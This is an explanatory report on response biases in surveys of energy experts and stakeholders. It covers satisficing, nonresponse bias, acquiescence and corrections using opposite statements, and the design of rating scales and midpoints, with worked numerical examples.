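# Response biases in surveys of experts and stakeholders for energy policy research

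## What response bias is and where energy research meets it

Response bias is a systematic difference between the answers people give in a survey and their actual views, knowledge or behaviour. It matters to energy research because many of the field's figures on future costs, likely developments and political support come from standardised surveys, in which researchers ask every respondent the same questions with the same answer options. Respondents may be experts, whom researchers choose for their knowledge of the subject, or stakeholders, who are people or organisations with an interest in the outcome, and many are both. An engineer at a turbine manufacturer, for example, knows a great deal about wind costs and also earns a living from wind.

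A survey might ask people how much extra they would pay on their energy bills to help the environment. Someone willing to pay £52 a year should answer £1 if asked for a weekly amount. But £1 a week sounds like less than £52 a year, so the same person might well answer £2, which comes to £104 a year. YouGov's *Question-wording and green levies* (2013) describes an experiment on this effect, which split a representative sample of British adults into three groups and had them think in annual, monthly or weekly amounts. If answers to such versions, converted to the same period, differ by more than chance would produce, at least one version carries response bias.

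In *Antworttendenzen in standardisierten Umfragen*, a guideline from the German social science institute GESIS, Bogner and Landrock (2015) trace response bias to the social nature of surveys. Respondents react to everything about the situation, not just the content of the question.

### From question to answer

Suppose a survey asks an expert how likely it is that wind and solar will supply 80 per cent of the country's electricity in 2040, with five options from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Survey psychologists divide answering into four steps. The respondent has to understand the question, search memory for relevant information, form a judgement from it, and fit that judgement to one of the options. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, applied this scheme to attitudes, where respondents retrieve beliefs and feelings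 from memory.

Things can go wrong at every step. "Supply" might mean domestic generation over the year or the share of consumption after imports and exports, and two experts who read it differently are answering different questions. An engineer who has spent the month fighting over a delayed grid connection will probably recall delays. Weighing those delays against falling battery prices is hard, so the engineer may settle for a rough impression. When filling in the form, an expert whose view is "likely if the new transmission lines get built, otherwise no" finds no box for it. People also edit answers they would rather not reveal at this last step, perhaps because their employer sells gas turbines. The remedy depends on the step, and Lenzner and Menold (2016), in *Question Wording*, organize their advice to questionnaire writers by the same four tasks.

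### Satisficing, and what follows for experts

Taking all four steps carefully requires effort, and a respondent may have to do it fifty times in one questionnaire. In 1956 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, used the word "satisficing" (from "satisfy" and "suffice") for settling on something good enough. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin brought the idea to survey research in 1987. A respondent who satisfices weakly still takes every step, but superficially, and so tends to pick the first acceptable option or agree with any statement presented. A respondent who satisfices strongly skips steps, such as by ticking the same scale point all the way down a list or answering "don't know" just to move on. Bogner and Landrock note that in the extreme case, the respondent does not read the question at all.

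Krosnick's 1991 version of the theory relates the behaviour to three conditions:

probability of satisficing = (a₁ × task difficulty) ÷ (a₂ × ability × a₃ × motivation)

The a's are weights. The ratio is useful because its conditions multiply, so a loss of interest harms answers more on a hard question than on an easy one. The ratio can exceed one, so it can't be read as a true probability.

*Satisficing in Surveys*, by Roberts and three co-authors, reviewed 141 journal articles from 1987 to 2015. Of the articles that examined task difficulty, 74 per cent found a significant effect on answer quality, compared with 68 per cent for motivation and 61 per cent for ability. There is less support for the theory's claim that these three conditions multiply each other's effects. Sixty-four articles looked at more than one condition and could have tested for this, but only half of them reported a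 significant interaction. Support also varies by type of shortcut. On the effects of answer order, 22 articles supported the theory and 6 contradicted it, but on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, 8 supported it and 6 contradicted it. People also agree out of politeness or cultural habit, which have little to do with effort. Journals tend to prefer positive findings, so the evidence for the theory is probably somewhat weaker than these counts suggest.

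The theory implies that experts could take either fewer or more shortcuts than the public. They know more, which raises ability, and they usually care about the topic, which raises motivation. But researchers also ask them harder questions, such as the tenth percentile of offshore wind costs in 2050, and they answer between meetings, which lowers motivation. Suppose, for illustration, that an expert has twice a layperson's ability and half the motivation, and faces a question twice as hard. The ratio of difficulty to the product of ability and motivation is then double the layperson's. One would therefore expect experts to answer carefully on their own specialism and early in the questionnaire, and to take shortcuts in long batteries of items on technologies they don't work on.

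This is still mostly a prediction, because experiments on professional respondents are much rarer than experiments on the public. In Roberts's review, 36 articles measured ability by the respondent's highest level of education, and only 4 by knowledge of the subject, the ability that makes someone an expert. Education alone does not reliably prevent response bias. *Is undesirable answer behaviour consistent across surveys?* reports that higher-educated respondents gave fewer neutral answers but more often chose options near the top of the list, and that no age or education group showed a particular undesirable behaviour across all or nearly all the surveys.

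The evidence on long questionnaires is more direct, though it too comes from the general public. Roberts, Eva and colleagues (2010), in *Data Quality in Telephone Surveys and the Effect of Questionnaire Length*, randomly assigned people in Germany, Hungary, Poland and Switzerland to telephone interviews of about 30, 45 or 60 minutes. The same well-being questions came at a different point in each version, and answers were of lower quality when the questions came later. Busy professionals probably also give lower-quality answers late in a long questionnaire.

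A lobbyist who works out which answer will look best in the final report, and gives it, is answering strategically. This takes more effort than answering honestly, so it differs from satisficing, which covers only careless answers. Making the questionnaire shorter or easier will not prevent it.

### Errors that a larger sample removes, and errors that it leaves

A simple way to keep the different errors apart is to write each answer as a sum:

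observed answer = true position + systematic error + random error

Random error comes from slips, moods and passing distractions and pushes answers up as often as down, whereas systematic error pushes them in one direction. A larger sample reduces only the random error. Suppose experts expect the cost of a technology to fall by 30 per cent on average, the wording of the question adds 5 percentage points to every answer, and individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 25 experts, the standard error of the average is 4 points, and the 95 per cent interval around an average of 35 runs from about 27 to 43, which includes the true average of 30. With 400 experts, the standard error falls to 1 point and the interval narrows to 33–37, which excludes 30.

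A comparison can be accurate even when both estimates are biased, provided the error is the same on both sides. If a team repeats the survey five years later with the same wording and the same 5-point error, the measured change is still correct. Results can be misleading when bias shifts some groups' answers more than others', or when careless respondents tick the same point for everything, which creates false correlations between items. *Satisficing*, an early paper on the idea, warns that such shortcuts can dramatically distort conclusions from correlations.

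The sum above says nothing about who answers. That is a separate problem, and it arises even if every respondent is perfectly candid. Koch and Blohm (2016), in *Nonresponse Bias*, give the formula for an average:

nonresponse bias = nonresponse rate × (average of respondents − average of nonrespondents)

Suppose 40 per cent of the invited stakeholders reply to a survey on carbon pricing. Their average support is 70 out of 100, while the nonrespondents would have averaged 50. The bias is the nonrespondents' share multiplied by the difference between the two averages, 0.6 × 20, or 12 points. If the nonrespondents had held the same views, the bias would have been zero at the same response rate. The response rate therefore only limits how large the bias can be, and the same questionnaire can give a badly biased estimate for carbon pricing and an accurate one for grid fees. Koch and Blohm report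 that, in a German survey of the general public, a supplementary study with a response rate of 63 per cent differed on only a few variables from the main study, which had a rate of 40 per cent.

With experts, the choice of whom to invite matters at least as much. *Forecasting Wind Energy Costs and Cost Drivers* (Wiser and Seel, 2016) reports a survey of 482 wind specialists worldwide, of whom 163 replied. The organisers had marked 42 of the 482 in advance as "leading" experts, and the 22 of these who replied expected larger cost reductions than the other 141 respondents. A team that had taken the more traditional approach of surveying only a small elite would have published a more optimistic forecast, without anyone giving a biased answer. Pollsters can compare a public sample with official statistics, but there is no census of wind experts against which to check either group.

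Nonresponse and inaccurate answers may be linked. Bach (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, reasons that whatever makes people reluctant to take part in a survey may also make them report less accurately. A sixth reminder might therefore bring in people who would otherwise be missing, but also add poor answers.

Lastly, experts can report their beliefs accurately and still be wrong. If a specialist believes that costs will fall by 30 per cent, writes 30 per cent, and costs then fall by 60 per cent, the error lies in the specialist's judgement, not in the survey response. The distinction is less clear for anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen pulls their later estimate towards it. This is an error of judgement when the number comes from a report the expert read last year, but when it comes from the questionnaire, it makes sense to count it as response bias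 because the survey caused the error.

### What counts as the true answer

When a survey asks for a fact, such as the capacity of a firm's power plants, researchers can check the answer against records. When it asks an expert for a forecast, response bias is the difference between the answer and what the expert believed at the time, not between the answer and the eventual outcome. This bias is hard to measure because researchers can't observe the belief, even though they can eventually check a forecast for 2050 against the outcome.

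A true answer is harder still to define for opinions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people have no fixed attitudes on most political issues and answer from whatever ideas come to mind first. That would explain why people often change their answers when interviewers repeat a question. On this view, a member of the public has no single true position on, say, hydrogen subsidies, only a mix of considerations, and the wording of the question affects which of them come to mind. The argument concerns the mass public. A trade association with a written policy on hydrogen does have a position, and its energy director probably does too, though the two may differ and the questionnaire should make clear which one is wanted. Even the director may have no settled opinion on topics outside the association's business. A workable standard in such cases is the answer respondents would give if they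 understood the question, thought it over and had nothing to gain from the result. Nobody can observe that answer directly, which is one reason researchers in this field spend so much time comparing versions of a question.

### Where bias enters, and what energy researchers ask for

The English edition of the GESIS guideline, *Response Biases in Standardised Surveys*, groups the causes of response bias by whether they lie in the respondent, the interview situation or the questionnaire. Respondents bring habits such as agreeing with everything. The situation includes the interviewer's manner and the presence of other people, who at a stakeholder workshop might include a ministry official. The questionnaire contributes its wording, order and scales. These groups help researchers decide what to fix, but the causes interact. Anson (2024), in *Does exposure to political content drive survey satisficing?*,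 found that three emotionally charged political questions increased satisficing by roughly 1 percentage point, so the questionnaire affected respondents' effort. The effect is small, but energy surveys tend to contain such questions.

How much response bias matters depends on what researchers use the answers for. One common use is forecasting costs. The wind survey collected low, median and high estimates of the levelised cost of energy (the average cost per unit of electricity over a plant's life) for 2020, 2030 and 2050, partly to improve how planning models treat wind. Such estimates are hard to make, and respondents often work in the industry they are asked about.

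Scenario builders need ratings of how likely or desirable a development is, or of how strongly one development, such as a high carbon price, would promote another. They usually collect these ratings from panels or workshops, although *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses panels simulated by AI. The ratings depend heavily on what respondents take "likely" to mean.

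Surveys of stakeholder positions record who supports a levy, a power line or a nuclear plant, and how firmly. Respondents know that policymakers may read the results, so the main worry is that they may not answer candidly.

The remaining use is setting weights for criteria, such as how much land use or local jobs should count against cost when a planner compares technologies. *Beyond costs* (2025) surveyed Norwegian students about their preferences on generation technologies, types of transmission line and the local economy. The questionnaire was designed to fit the data needs of a model that optimises investment and operation in a net-zero electricity system. Students are not experts, but answers from a panel of engineers would enter the model in the same way, and any bias in the answers can carry through to policy findings.

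### The split-ballot experiment

Since the true position is out of sight, researchers mostly detect response bias by varying the question. In a split-ballot experiment they randomly give respondents different versions and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their true positions, and also in who was willing to reply. Subtract one group's average from the other's and all of that drops out:

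average A − average B = systematic error A − systematic error B + chance difference

Apart from chance, the remaining difference comes from the wording, the order or whatever else the researchers varied. Pollsters were already using the method in the 1940s, and 65 per cent of the articles in Roberts's review use it. In *Questionnaire Design Effects in Climate Change Surveys*, Schuldt, Roh and Schwarz (2015) used it with 2,041 American Democrats and Republicans, varying the wording and order of questions on climate change. They suggest that questionnaire design may exaggerate the gap between the parties.

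An error that affects both versions equally cancels out in the subtraction, so a difference of zero does not mean that either version is free of bias. Even a large difference does not show which version is closer to the truth.

There are also few experts to survey. If answers again have a standard deviation of 20 points, splitting 163 wind experts into halves gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the difference between versions, too wide to detect the 5-point wording effect imagined above. With 2,041 members of the public, the margin falls below 2 points. Energy researchers who want to know how a wording affects experts therefore often have to infer it from experiments on non-experts.

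## Wording questions to avoid automatic agreement

Many energy surveys ask respondents whether they agree with a statement. This format can overstate support because of acquiescence, or automatic agreement. The problem matters most when researchers set a threshold for consensus in advance, such as 70 per cent agreement.

For its *Renewables Global Futures Report* (2017), REN21, an international network that promotes renewable energy, asked experts from around the world whether a fully renewable energy system is feasible. REN21 (2019) later reported that more than 70 per cent of the 114 experts considered a global transition to 100 per cent renewables feasible and realistic. Slides from the International Solar Energy Society (ISES, 2017) give the figure as 71 per cent, or about 81 people. If two of them had answered differently, it would have been 69 per cent. To find out whether acquiescence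 inflated the result, researchers would have to put the opposite statement to a comparable group of experts.

### Why people agree

Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, give three explanations for automatic agreement, each with some evidence. Some people are naturally polite and dislike contradicting anyone. Others take the statement for the researcher's opinion and defer to it. The third explanation is that people check a claim by first searching their memory for reasons it might be true, and those who want to save effort stop there. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes a similar idea, that people automatically accept a statement while reading it and need a second, more effortful step to reject it.

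The explanations for acquiescence have different implications for experts. A professor of power engineering is unlikely to defer to a doctoral student who is running a survey. Politeness may still play a part, because energy research is a small field and experts often know the team that is asking. Steinmetz and Posten (2020), in *Guidelines on Acquiescence in Marketing Research*, report that people agreed more when they imagined a friend, rather than a stranger, reading their answers. The search for reasons to agree could be a particular problem for experts. Asked whether hydrogen will be important for heating, a specialist can think of a promising pilot project within seconds, while a layperson may think of nothing. The specialist also knows the counterarguments but has to think for longer to recall them. This is conjecture, but it suggests that knowledge protects against acquiescence only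 when experts take the time to use it.

### The experiments with opposite statements

A split-ballot experiment can measure acquiescence if its two versions are opposite statements. If nobody agrees automatically, the share who agree with a statement should match the share who disagree with its opposite, apart from chance. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, ran this test with 53 questions in six surveys of the public in the United States and China. For example, some respondents judged the claim "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others judged the claim that he did not. On 52 of the 53 questions, a belief looked more common when respondents could express it by agreeing.

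The size of the gap varied widely. Sixty-four per cent agreed that the FBI director had alerted Congress to new Clinton emails in October 2016, but only 22 per cent rejected the statement that he had not. Among Americans, the two versions of a question about whether China had created the coronavirus as a weapon produced almost the same result. On an item similar to the opinion questions in stakeholder surveys, 80 per cent agreed that presidential candidates should accept a narrow defeat, while 52 per cent disagreed that they need not accept it. With a 70 per cent threshold, only the first wording would have produced a consensus.

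The gaps were about as large when the researchers paid for correct answers, so carelessness is probably not the whole explanation. They were generally larger in China, perhaps because many of the statements concerned American affairs that respondents there knew little about. If so, experts would be most prone to automatic agreement on questions outside their specialism.

Acquiescence also distorted comparisons between groups. People agreed more readily with statements that suited their politics. For the most widely reported fake news stories, the link between ideology and belief was 45 per cent weaker when respondents had to disagree to express the belief. *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports on 160 tests of how acquiescence affects relationships between political attitudes, and finds that it can reverse their sign. If stakeholders behave in the same way, an agree–disagree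 survey could exaggerate differences in opinion between, say, gas companies and environmental groups.

### Education and the quality of the sample

Hill and Roberts originally found more acquiescence among less educated respondents, as researchers had since the 1960s. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* (Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein, 2026) traced this result to a coding error. The education variable had eight categories, but in one survey the platform had recorded 14 of the 2,055 respondents as −3105, its code for "none of the above". Without these 14 values, the relationship reversed, and people with postgraduate degrees appeared to acquiesce the most.

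The finding that acquiescence rises with education, which would be worrying for expert surveys, did not hold up in better data. In August 2025, Cruz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,193 people on the original platform and 3,036 on a higher-quality panel, where they could check each person's stated education against the company's records. On the original platform, the version that invited agreement raised apparent belief by 11.7 percentage points, compared with 14.7 in the original data, and acquiescence again rose with education. On the better panel, the effect was only 4.9 points and was unrelated to education. They conclude that inattentive respondents and people who lied about their degrees had produced the link with education. A weaker version of that link remained among respondents on the original platform who passed every attention check.

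There is no good evidence that highly educated people acquiesce more than others, but on the better panel they did not clearly acquiesce less either. Political knowledge made no difference, but it was measured with four basic questions, such as who holds the majority in Congress, so the result is weak evidence about people who work on a subject every day. The respondents were also judging American political news, which is very different from an engineer judging a claim about grid stability. Experts may well acquiesce less on questions they have thought about for years, but these experiments cannot confirm it.

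The finding about survey quality applies more directly to energy research. A team that invites experts by name has a good idea of who is answering, but one that circulates an open link or buys a sample of "energy professionals" from a panel company has to take people's word for their credentials.

### Correcting a result with two statements

Suppose a team gives random halves of a panel opposite statements. In one half, 72 per cent agree with the statement, and in the other, 44 per cent agree with its opposite. The two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, so some people would apparently have agreed with either. Let *a* be the share who always agree, and let *t* be the share of everyone else who truly support the statement. Then:

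agreement with the statement = a + (1 − a) × t = 0.72

agreement with the opposite = a + (1 − a) × (1 − t) = 0.44

Adding the two equations gives 1 + a = 1.16, so a = 0.16. True support among the remaining respondents is (0.72 − 0.16) ÷ 0.84, or 67 per cent, which is below a 70 per cent threshold.

This leaves open what the people who always agree actually think. Hill and Roberts use a slightly different correction, which assumes that acquiescence shifts the two versions by equal amounts in opposite directions. They take the midpoint between the 72 per cent who agree with the statement and the 56 per cent who reject its opposite, which is 64 per cent. This assumes that half of those who always agree really support the statement. Support in the whole panel would be 56 per cent if none of them did and 72 per cent if all of them did. For it to reach 70 per cent, seven in eight of them would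 have to really support the statement.

Acquiescence inflates support for unpopular positions the most. In this model the excess is *a* × (1 − *t*), or about 5 points in the example. With the same value of *a*, a statement that only 10 per cent truly support would get 24 per cent agreement, while one with 95 per cent support would gain less than a point. If only 5 per cent of the panel always agreed, roughly the level on the better American panel, 72 per cent agreement would correspond to true support of 70.5 per cent, which would still count as consensus.

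This works only if the second statement is a true opposite of the first. Suppose the first is "Renewable sources can meet all of the country's electricity demand by 2050" and the second is "The country will still burn gas for electricity in 2050". An expert who thinks a fully renewable supply is possible but politically unlikely will agree with both, without contradiction. If 10 per cent of the panel hold this view, only 6 per cent are agreeing automatically. True support is then (0.56 + 0.10) ÷ 0.94, or just over 70 per cent.

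A pair of opposing statements can also fail to cover every view. Someone who wants to keep existing nuclear plants but build no more will reject both "The country should expand nuclear power" and "The country should phase out nuclear power". If 10 per cent of the panel in the example reject both statements, the share who always agree rises to 26 per cent and true support among the rest falls to 62 per cent. The calculation has to include neutral answers for the same reason.

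Hill and Roberts checked whether faulty opposites could explain their results. The only gap in the wrong direction came from a question about the attacks of 11 September 2001, whose negation they suspect was badly phrased. But average acquiescence was slightly higher for the 35 questions with unambiguous opposites (8.9 points) than for the rest (7.3 points). They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether acquiescence is equally strong in both versions, and advise researchers to publish the result from each version as well as the corrected result.

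Small panels also make automatic agreement hard to measure. With 114 experts split into halves of 57, the estimate of 16 per cent would have a margin of error of about 17 points, so the team could not rule out that nobody was agreeing automatically. Showing everyone both statements would avoid splitting the panel, but respondents who notice the pair may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

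### Statements that argue a case

People who write agree–disagree statements are also tempted to include an argument. YouGov tested the effect of such arguments by asking three random groups of the British public about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. When a statement in favour of leaving mentioned better border control, 38 per cent agreed. When a statement in favour of staying mentioned protecting fundamental rights, 61 per cent agreed and only 21 per cent disagreed. Asked a neutral question, 20 per cent favoured leaving and 48 per cent favoured staying. Acquiescence probably accounts for some of the difference, because only the loaded versions used an agree–disagree format.

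A second YouGov experiment used questions that contained no arguments. When asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, 22 per cent of respondents agreed. Adding "or disagree" made no real difference, with 24 per cent agreeing. When the question instead asked whether the government was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17 per cent chose "too little". YouGov attributes the drop of 5 to 7 points to acquiescence, but the last version also offered "about the right amount" as an answer, which may explain part of the drop.

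An appeal to authority can also push respondents toward agreement. Lenzner and Menold recommend deleting the reference to "leading scientists" from a question that opens with their opinion. An expert survey that opens with "Most grid operators consider permitting reform urgent" has the same fault, and may be especially awkward for a respondent who works for a grid operator. Lenzner and Menold also warn against hidden assumptions. The statement "Grid expansion is too slow because permits take too long" assumes that expansion is too slow. Someone who thinks the pace is fine cannot sensibly answer it, because disagreeing could also mean that something other than permits is to blame.

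### Three alternatives to a plain statement

The table shows how a team could rewrite the earlier statement about renewable electricity.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Agree–disagree | Do you agree or disagree? "Renewable sources can meet all of the country's electricity demand by 2050." |
| Balanced pair | Half the panel gets the statement above. The other half gets "Renewable sources cannot meet all of the country's electricity demand by 2050." |
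| Forced choice | Which is closer to your view? By 2050, renewable sources can meet all of the country's electricity demand, or the country will still need other sources to meet it. |
| Item-specific | What is the largest share of the country's electricity demand that renewable sources could meet by 2050? Less than 40%, 40–59%, 60–79%, 80–99%, 100% |

A balanced pair of statements measures acquiescence but does not prevent it. The team can correct the overall percentage, but does not know which individual answers to trust. Negated statements also cause confusion. To say that full renewable supply is possible, a respondent has to disagree that it is impossible. Lenzner and Menold point out that readers easily overlook a "not", and *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) found that agree–disagree items containing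 "not" gave less reliable answers. However, *Accentuating the Negative?* compared negatively and positively worded items on political influence in a 2004 Canadian panel and found no evidence that the negative ones were problematic. Writers can often avoid "not" by describing the opposite position in positive terms, but the new statement may no longer be a true opposite.

A forced-choice question asks respondents to choose between opposing statements, so they have no single statement to agree with. Cruz and colleagues prefer this approach in most cases. They cite the American National Election Studies, which ask people which of two opposing claims is more likely to be true, and then how confident they are. Hill and Roberts also expect forced choice to reduce acquiescence, although a multiple-choice format they tested showed no clear advantage. The two positions have to be equally well worded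 and together cover what respondents might think. For example, an expert whose answer depends on whether neighbouring countries export power will find both options in the table too simple.

Item-specific questions, which some researchers call construct-specific, ask directly about the quantity or quality of interest and name it in the answer options. Agree–disagree questions require extra steps, which Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019) describe in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*. Respondents have to work out which quantity the statement is about, decide where they stand on it, compare that with the level in the statement, and judge whether the distance amounts to agreement. Saris and colleagues also note that some people use "strongly disagree" to express an extreme position and others to express certainty. In the energy example, an expert who thinks renewables could supply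 95 per cent of demand and one who thinks 30 per cent would both disagree with the original statement, but they would give different answers to the item-specific version.

### Do item-specific questions give better answers?

The strongest evidence in favour comes from the European Social Survey, a large survey of the general public. Saris and colleagues had respondents answer questions on the same subject twice, about an hour apart, in different formats. They then estimated the quality of each question, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences in opinion:

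quality = reliability × validity

Reliability falls when answers contain random error, and validity falls when the question format affects them. Across 14 countries, an item-specific question on how often doctors discuss a treatment with the patient had a quality of 0.74. The corresponding agree–disagree statement with "usually" had a reliability of 0.59 and a validity of 0.62, and therefore a quality of 0.37. A version with "rarely" scored 0.20. On whether doctors keep the whole truth from patients, the item-specific question scored 0.21, lower than the "usually" statement at 0.48. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents did not know what doctors were keeping from them. Better answer options cannot make up for missing knowledge, so a survey that asks wind specialists about nuclear waste may get poor answers even with item-specific questions.

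Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They analysed an experiment in the American National Election Study on whether people feel able to influence politics. As Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues summarise it, the two formats did not differ in reliability or in concurrent validity, which is how well answers fit with related measures. Item-specific questions were no more valid even among respondents prone to acquiescence, who should benefit most from them. The two studies define validity differently, so both results can be right, because a format may influence the answers less without making them fit better with other measures.

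Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 64 people in Wisconsin. The agree–disagree scale was more reliable, neither scale was more valid, and some item-specific questions drew more answers towards the last options. The higher reliability is hard to interpret because people who agree with everything also answer consistently, but the item-specific questions seemed to make people think harder. Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues (2022) review the research as a whole in *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*. They describe the results as somewhat mixed but find that more studies favour item-specific questions, which they recommend for most purposes.

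Energy researchers have a further reason to follow that advice, because a modeller can use an estimate that renewables could meet at most 80 per cent of demand but can do little with "somewhat disagree". The advantage is smaller for questions of principle, such as whether households or industry should pay for grid expansion. These may have no natural quantity to ask about, and a forced choice is often better.

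None of these experiments involved energy experts. There appears to be no published test in which random halves of an energy expert panel received opposite statements, or agree–disagree and item-specific versions of the same question. The organisers of a large panel could easily run one by reversing a random selection of statements for each respondent. A single statement would reveal only a very large effect, but averaging over twenty or thirty statements would give a much more precise estimate of how readily experts agree with statements regardless of their content.

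## Choosing the rating scale and offering a "don't know" option

Item-specific questions give respondents no statement to agree with automatically, but respondents still have to fit their judgement to a scale, and people use scales differently. A response style is a preference for certain parts of a scale regardless of the question's content, such as the ends (extreme response style) or the centre (midpoint response style).

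Suppose two panels of 100 experts each hold the same views on heat pump subsidies. If one could measure support from 0 to 100, each panel would have 20 people at 20, 20 at 50, 40 at 75 and 20 at 95. Members of panel A tick "strongly support" if their support is 70 or higher and "strongly oppose" if it is 30 or lower. Members of panel B tick those answers only if their support is above 90 or below 10.

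| | Strongly oppose (1) | Oppose (2) | Neither (3) | Support (4) | Strongly support (5) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Panel B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

Strong support looks three times as common in panel A, and the panel also looks more divided. The total share in support is 60 per cent in both panels, which makes it a safer figure to compare. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas give a real example in their review of response styles. Studies had typically found that men and women differ in passive leadership, but women also choose both ends of rating scales more often, which introduces systematic error into the comparison. The same kind of error could affect an energy survey that compares countries or professions.

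### Number of points and labels

Short scales encourage extreme answers because the two endpoints make up half the options on a four-point scale but only two of the seven on a seven-point scale. Weijters, Cabooter and Schillewaert (2010) tested this in *The Effect of Rating Scale Format on Response Styles* with 1,207 Belgian men from an online panel. Each man was randomly assigned a scale of four to seven points, with labels on every point or only on the ends. Extreme answers were less common when the scale had more degrees of agreement, when it had a midpoint, and when every point was labelled.

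Labelling every point also made people agree more. On five-point scales, 25 per cent said they would like to try a product when only the ends were labelled, compared with 39 per cent when every point was labelled. With about 150 people per version, the margin of error on this difference is about 10 points, but a second question produced a similar difference. Across all eight formats, agreement with the first question ranged from 25 to 61 per cent, so a finding that "most experts agree" may result from the choice of scale.

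Menold and Bogner (2016), in *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires*, nevertheless favour full labels, because most studies find them more reliable and respondents prefer them. A second experiment by Weijters and colleagues, with 226 British respondents, supports labelling only the ends. Attitudes to everyday activities explained on average 47 per cent of the variation in people's intentions when only the ends of the attitude scale had labels, and 36 per cent when all points did. However, respondents stated their intentions as percentages, and the end-labelled scale may have predicted them better simply because it is more like a percentage scale. Weijters and colleagues suggest full labels for reporting opinions and end labels for regression models. Most expert surveys report opinions, so full labels usually suit them better, because they show readers what each rating means.

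Menold and Bogner recommend rating scales with five to seven points, although some studies found that quality kept rising on longer scales. Weijters and colleagues advise five points for the general public and seven for students, who are used to questionnaires and have strong verbal skills. Experts probably resemble students in these ways. It is best not to use negative numbers on any scale, because respondents avoid them and give more positive answers.

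### What a midpoint can mean

Suppose a survey asks how satisfied people are with the government's hydrogen strategy. A grid planner who finds it mediocre ticks "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied". So does a solar developer who has never read it, a consultant who doesn't care, and a researcher who likes the funding but dislikes the targets. Martinsson (2019) lists such reasons from earlier research and points out that they undermine the usual assumption that the midpoint lies between the positive and negative answers.

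Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, measured how often people choose the midpoint because they have no opinion. Interviewers asked members of the British public about the European Commission, nanotechnology or genetically modified food, and then asked those who had chosen "neither/nor" why. Between three-quarters and nine-tenths had no opinion, and only one or two in ten held a view in the middle. The researchers had deliberately picked topics that few people think about, so the share without an opinion is probably lower on familiar ones. Among people without an opinion, those who said they were interested in politics or science were more likely to choose the midpoint rather than admit that they didn't know, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for nanotechnology. The researchers suggest that interested people feel they ought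 to have a view.

Dropping the midpoint also seems to push people without strong views towards disagreement. In the Belgian experiment, respondents agreed with both or disagreed with both of two supposedly opposite statements 57 to 65 per cent of the time on scales without a midpoint, and 11 to 38 per cent of the time on scales with one. Much of this was probably not real contradiction, since a person with lukewarm feelings can reject both "I love this brand" and "I find this a very bad brand". Rejecting both statements was far more common than accepting both. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale Sensitive Response Behavior*, found something similar among Austrian students, who gave a larger share of dissatisfied answers on two of three sets of questions when the scale had no midpoint. A stakeholder survey without a midpoint could therefore make its respondents look more critical than they are.

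The midpoint's label matters too. In *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, Stefkovics and Höhne (2024) randomly assigned 4,679 Germans to different scales for rating statements about their personality. On whether they tend to criticise others, 41 per cent chose the midpoint when it was labelled "it depends", compared with about 26 per cent when it was labelled "neither/nor". The scales' other labels also differed slightly, so the midpoint label may not explain the whole gap. Even so, "it depends" is a risky label in an expert survey, because an expert can truthfully say it about almost any energy question.

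### A midpoint that stands for current policy

Many policy questions ask for a change relative to today, such as more or less support for a technology. The natural centre of such a scale is the status quo, but questionnaires often leave it unlabelled. Gschwend and Proksch (2010), in *Improving the Measurement of Policy Preferences in Surveys*, tested the effect of labelling it. Before the 2009 German election, 985 respondents placed the parties and themselves on an 11-point scale from lower taxes with less social spending to higher taxes with more social spending. A random half saw point 6 labelled "things should remain the same". All respondents could answer "don't know".

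The label reduced missing answers. Among respondents with no party loyalty and little knowledge of tax rates, it made people 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to place a given party, though the effect was not statistically significant for the Social Democrats and only marginally so for the liberal FDP. It also seemed to change the positions people chose for themselves. The average FDP supporter moved from 5.2, close to the centre, to 3.6, which was to the right of the average Christian Democrat supporter instead of to the left. These groups were small and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the shift is only suggestive.

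Labelling the midpoint barely changed the parties' average positions across all respondents. Among those who knew the lowest income tax rate, however, it moved most parties further from the centre. Party supporters also placed themselves closer to their own party, with the typical (root-mean-square) distance falling from 3.1 to 2.6 points. Gschwend and Proksch take this as a sign of less measurement error. They expect similar benefits in expert surveys, but their informed respondents were voters who answered one tax question correctly.

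Surveys are harder to compare over time when the midpoint of the scale is "same as today". Suppose a respondent wants a carbon price of €100 per tonne. They would answer "higher than today" when the price is €60, but "same as today" once it reaches €100. A trend chart would then show falling support for carbon pricing, although the respondent's view hasn't changed. Researchers therefore have to record the current policy each time, even if the wording stays the same, or ask respondents directly for their preferred price.

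### Scale direction and grids

Whether a scale runs from negative to positive or the reverse can affect answers, because respondents who satisfice may take the first acceptable option. Höhne and Lenzner (2015), in *Investigating response order effects in web surveys using eye tracking*, followed the eye movements of 84 people in Germany as they answered four questions. Reversing the scale shifted the average answer by 0.09 standard deviations when the options ran across the screen and by 0.24 when they ran down it. Neither shift was statistically significant, and the researchers calculate that they would have needed about 500 people to confirm the larger one. On the vertical scales, most people never looked at the last option. The vertical questions always came second and covered a different topic, so layout may not be the only cause of the differences between the two formats.

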